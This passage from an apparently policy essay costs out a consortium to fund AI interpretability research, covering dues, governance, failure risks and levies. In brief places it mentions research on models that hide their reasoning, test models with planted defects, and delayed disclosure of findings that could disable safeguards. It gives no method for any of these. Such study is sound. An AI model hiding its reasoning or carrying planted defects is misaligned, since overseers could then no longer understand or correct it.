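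Dues based on revenue would also be very unstable. One percent of Anthropic's revenue was $14 million in the third quarter of 2025 and twelve times that a year later. Researchers cannot plan around a budget that changes so quickly, and a fall would be worse for them than a rise. Members could instead set each company's dues in dollars, based on its revenue, and fix them for three years.

The $1.38 billion total is 1.5 to 11 times the budget of the whole interpretability field, which illustrative estimates put at $122 million to $934 million. If members paid it in addition to funding their existing work, the field's budget would more than double.

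The same total is tiny compared with scaling investment. In *Follow the CAPEX*, Fitzgerald (2026) adds up the 2026 capital spending forecasts of Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft and gets $720 billion to $740 billion. SpaceX's AI business spent another $16.4 billion in the third quarter, or about $66 billion at a yearly rate. The dues would be less than 0.2 percent of the combined amount. Some of this spending serves ordinary cloud customers, but even if only a tenth of it made models more capable, the dues would be less than 2 percent of that tenth. A 1 percent fee could therefore transform interpretability research while barely reducing the dollar gap between its funding and scaling investment.

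Anthropic's dues would be a somewhat larger share of its own computing costs. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (2026) covers the first half of the year, when dues of 1 percent of revenue would have been $163 million, or 1.8 percent of the computing and infrastructure expense.

The developers have enough cash to pay the dues. Anthropic had $146.6 billion in cash, short-term investments and available credit at the end of September. Its third-quarter non-cash charges for matching employees' charitable donations were $2 billion, nearly three times a year's dues. But it made an operating loss of $567 million that quarter, which dues would have increased by 30 percent. OpenAI's operating loss was $10.9 billion, so its dues would have added less than 1 percent. Investors who want profits might still object to either payment.

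### Why SEMATECH's cap needs at least seven members

SEMATECH capped each company's contribution at 15 percent of the private half of the consortium's budget. Under that cap, six members could pay at most 90 percent of the private half, so a consortium would need at least seven to raise the full amount. If it had only seven, they would have to be nearly equal in size.

SEMATECH's cap suited the large membership its planners expected. Tech Monitor reported at the time that they were thinking of 20 to 30 members. The average share would then be 3 to 5 percent, so the cap would affect only the largest companies. The Frontier Model Forum has six members, which is too few to use the same rule.

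The three developers in the revenue table could raise only 45 percent of their target under the cap. With a target of $1.38 billion, each would pay $207 million, for a total of $622 million. The 1 percent rule would have no effect, because all three would pay the same amount even though Anthropic's revenue is more than twice SpaceX's.

A higher cap would solve the arithmetic problem but would also let one company provide half the money. Members could keep that company from dominating by each paying in proportion to revenue but having one seat on the board, as at the SGC. The largest payer might resent having the same vote as a company that paid less than half as much, but it would also gain the most if the research prevented a costly failure in its products.

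### A sample design

A realistic consortium would start at a lower rate, because the field could not quickly spend $1.38 billion a year. At 0.1 percent of revenue, Anthropic would pay $68 million a year, OpenAI $40 million and SpaceX $30 million, a total of $138 million. Google and other developers could join on the same terms. With no minimum fee, a start-up with $50 million in revenue would pay $50,000.

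Governments and charities would add $1 for every $2 in cash dues. This would bring in $69 million a year and raise the annual budget to $207 million, close to SEMATECH's without adjusting for inflation. Raising the $69 million would be difficult, since it is nearly twice what the Alignment Project raised in total. Several funders should contribute, because Natcast collapsed when its one large funder withdrew.

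Matching would also increase what each member gains from the others' payments. Flamm and Wang point out that it could push the spillover rate, β, above 1. If β is 0.8 without matching, a rival's dollar plus a 50-cent match would be worth as much to a firm as $1.20 of its own research spending.

The public funders would need influence without day-to-day control. The Department of Defense's *Memorandum of Understanding SEMATECH* required SEMATECH to develop an annual operating plan in consultation with the defence secretary and an advisory council. An interpretability consortium could go further by giving half its board seats to funders and outside scientists and the other half to the companies.

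Its work would run as follows:

1. Each member and public funder privately sends the managers a list of questions. A company might ask, for example, how to tell whether a model is hiding its reasoning.
2. The managers combine similar questions, remove details that could identify a company and publish a single list.
3. Research teams propose ways to answer the questions. Outside reviewers choose among them and fund at least two competing methods for each important question.
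4. Teams develop their methods on open-weights models and publish the code.
5. Successful teams then send their code to a secure system inside each member company, which runs it on a recent private model. The model's parameters stay with the company.
6. The teams publish how well each method worked. Details that would help someone switch off a safeguard go first to the model's owner and to other developers at risk, and the teams can publish them after a fixed delay.

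Confidential nomination would protect AI developers less well than drug companies. With only three companies, each could set aside its own questions and know that every other question came from one of two rivals or a public funder. A question about hidden reasoning might reveal that a competitor had found it in an unreleased model. The managers would need many questions from universities and charities to hide which ones the companies had nominated.

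Only members could nominate questions, have new methods run on their own models and meet the researchers, whom they might later hire. The tools would be free to everyone. This arrangement is closest to the SGC's, with SRC's emphasis on training.

One way to divide the first year's $207 million would be:

| Purpose | Amount |
|---|---|
| 100 researchers at universities and nonprofits, at $1 million each | $100 million |
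| Secure access and large experiments on private models | $40 million |
| Building and maintaining shared software | $25 million |
| 200 doctoral students, at $100,000 each | $20 million |
| Test models with planted defects | $15 million |
| Management and auditing | $7 million |

These amounts are illustrative, but the proportions matter. Universities rarely have money for software upkeep. Developers are unlikely to provide generous access if it uses chips they could rent to customers, so the consortium would pay them for computing at cost. Payment would also remove one excuse for withdrawing access after an embarrassing result.

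### How the consortium could fail

Members might cut their own research after joining. If each dollar of dues replaced 50 cents of in-house spending, the field would gain $138 million instead of $207 million. If it replaced a full dollar, only the $69 million in matching funds would be new. SEMATECH's record does not settle which is more likely.

The consortium could require each member to keep a minimum number of interpretability researchers and let an auditor check the total. This would protect the skills a company needs to use outside results and still let it stop building tools that the consortium already provides. Fixing members' research budgets instead would preserve duplication.

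Large developers could also keep embarrassing questions off the agenda, and equal votes would not prevent this if they all wanted to avoid the same subject. The outside scientists could control a fifth of the budget, about $41 million, with no company voting on how they spend it. Companies could still obstruct such work by refusing access to their models, so the access rules would have to cover projects the companies dislike.

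Losing a member is a greater danger with three members than with fourteen. If Anthropic left, the consortium would lose $68 million in dues and $34 million in matching funds, almost half its budget. Even established consortia lose members. A notice in the Federal Register (2015) lists five companies that had withdrawn from SEMATECH, including the equipment maker Applied Materials and the chipmaker Freescale. A two-year notice period, like SEMATECH's original one, would give research teams time to adjust. The consortium could also keep a year's dues in reserve, though this would delay some research.

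Two years' notice would not help if a company kept paying but stopped cooperating. It could send inexperienced staff to meetings and offer access only to an old model. The contract would therefore need to guarantee a minimum amount of computing time on a recent model, defined, for instance, as one the company had released within the past year.

### How much money the field can absorb

Absorptive capacity can also mean the amount of money a whole field can spend well. Interpretability had perhaps a few hundred researchers in 2025. If a consortium doubled the field's funding and the number of competent researchers stayed the same, much of the increase would go into higher salaries or weaker projects.

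Suppose the field starts with 400 researchers, grows by 30 percent a year and needs $1 million for each new researcher. It would have 520 researchers after one year, 879 after three and 1,485 after five. The extra money it could use would rise from $120 million in the first year to $479 million in the third and $1.09 billion in the fifth. It would take almost six years before the field could absorb the $1.38 billion that a 1 percent fee would raise, but it could absorb the $207 million budget within the second year.

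The result depends heavily on computing costs. If each researcher needed $5 million a year because experiments on leading models were expensive, the field could absorb $600 million more after one year. But a team that spends five times as much on chips may not learn five times as much. The rejected applications to the Alignment Project suggest that more people want to do safety research than existing funds can support, although some of them may not have been good enough to fund.

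The consortium could increase the supply of researchers by training students, as SRC does, but a doctorate takes years. Fellowships for experienced engineers would work faster. Several of Anthropic's released tools came from members of its fellowship programme, so newcomers can contribute quickly when they have good supervision. The number of experienced supervisors may then limit how many researchers the consortium can train. If members used higher pay to hire those supervisors away from universities, they would weaken the programmes the consortium funded.

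Automated research might ease this shortage. The Federation of American Scientists' memo suggests that AI companies could eventually use their most advanced systems to support interpretability research.

AI agents are most likely to help with tasks where they can measure success. They could adapt tools to new models, search for better training methods or try thousands of ways to find planted defects. A consortium could then spend more of its budget on computing and less on salaries, and the amount of funding the field could use productively would grow faster than its headcount.

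Other parts of interpretability are harder to automate in this way. When a defect arises naturally in a large private model, nobody knows the correct explanation in advance, so an agent could produce a convincing but wrong one. Even with a planted defect, Anthropic's AI investigator usually failed when it could not see the training data. People would still have to choose worthwhile questions and decide whether an answer was good enough to justify releasing a model. If agents produced many more results, people would also have more to check.

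Automation strengthens the case for paying for tests and model access early, because agents can work on a problem only if someone has defined success and given them a model to study. Automation is also a reason to avoid five-year plans that commit most of the money to salaries, since the best mix of people and computing could change within a year.

### Levies, public funding and required spending

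A government could replace voluntary dues with a levy, a compulsory payment from every developer above a certain size. At 0.1 percent of revenue, the three developers in the table would pay the same $138 million as in the sample design, but none could leave or free-ride. All would pay the same rate, so the levy would put none at a disadvantage.

A levy would still miss foreign developers that earned no revenue in the country, even though they could use the published tools. This would matter little for safety, because everyone gains when those developers examine their models more carefully. A bigger concern is that a later government could spend the money on something else or stop funding a laboratory it disliked. The law could reduce this risk by sending the levy directly to an independent body that Congress had explicitly created, which would also avoid the legal problem that ended Natcast.

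Governments could instead pay for interpretability from general taxes. Blomquist and colleagues note that calling AI safety a public good is an argument for more public investment, but they warn that collective responsibility should not make leading developers less accountable. If taxpayers funded all the research, they would be paying to reduce a danger that the developers create.

The Federation of American Scientists' memo lists several forms of public support, which would have different effects. Grants suit basic research because the money arrives before the results. Tax credits are simpler for companies but can reward work they would have done anyway. For example, a 20 percent credit would pay $8 million to a developer that would have spent $40 million on interpretability without it.

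The memo also recommends advance market commitments, in which a government promises to buy a product if someone develops one that meets a stated standard. For example, a government might promise $50 million for a tool that finds 80 percent of the defects in a secret set of test models. Taxpayers would pay nothing if nobody succeeded. But small university groups could not wait years for the money, and the test would have to be hard to game.

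Public purchasing could create demand for interpretable systems at little direct cost. The memo proposes that federal agencies count their lack of understanding of an AI system as a cost when they compare bids. If an agency received a $10 million bid for an opaque system and an $11 million bid for an interpretable one, a 15 percent penalty on the first would lead it to choose the second. This would give developers a commercial reason to invest in interpretability but make them less willing to share their best tools. Officials would also need a reliable way to rank systems by interpretability, which does not yet exist.

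A spending requirement would make each developer devote a share of its revenue or computing power to safety research, which it could do in-house. Developers could study their private models and would keep the skilled staff they need to use outside results. But they could also duplicate one another's work, keep their findings secret and relabel ordinary product maintenance as interpretability.

A law could combine a spending requirement with a consortium. It could, for example, require developers to spend 0.5 percent of revenue on interpretability, with at least a fifth going to the consortium for shared research. Anthropic would then spend $340 million a year, including at least $68 million for the consortium, which equals its dues in the sample design. The rest could pay for private investigations. Auditors would still have to check what counted as interpretability, but the shared portion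 would be easy to verify because it would be a cash payment.

The percentage should start low and rise only as the field grows. A large requirement imposed at once would make developers compete for the same few hundred researchers, many of whom now work at universities and nonprofits. Developers could then meet the requirement by hiring those people, and total interpretability research might hardly change.
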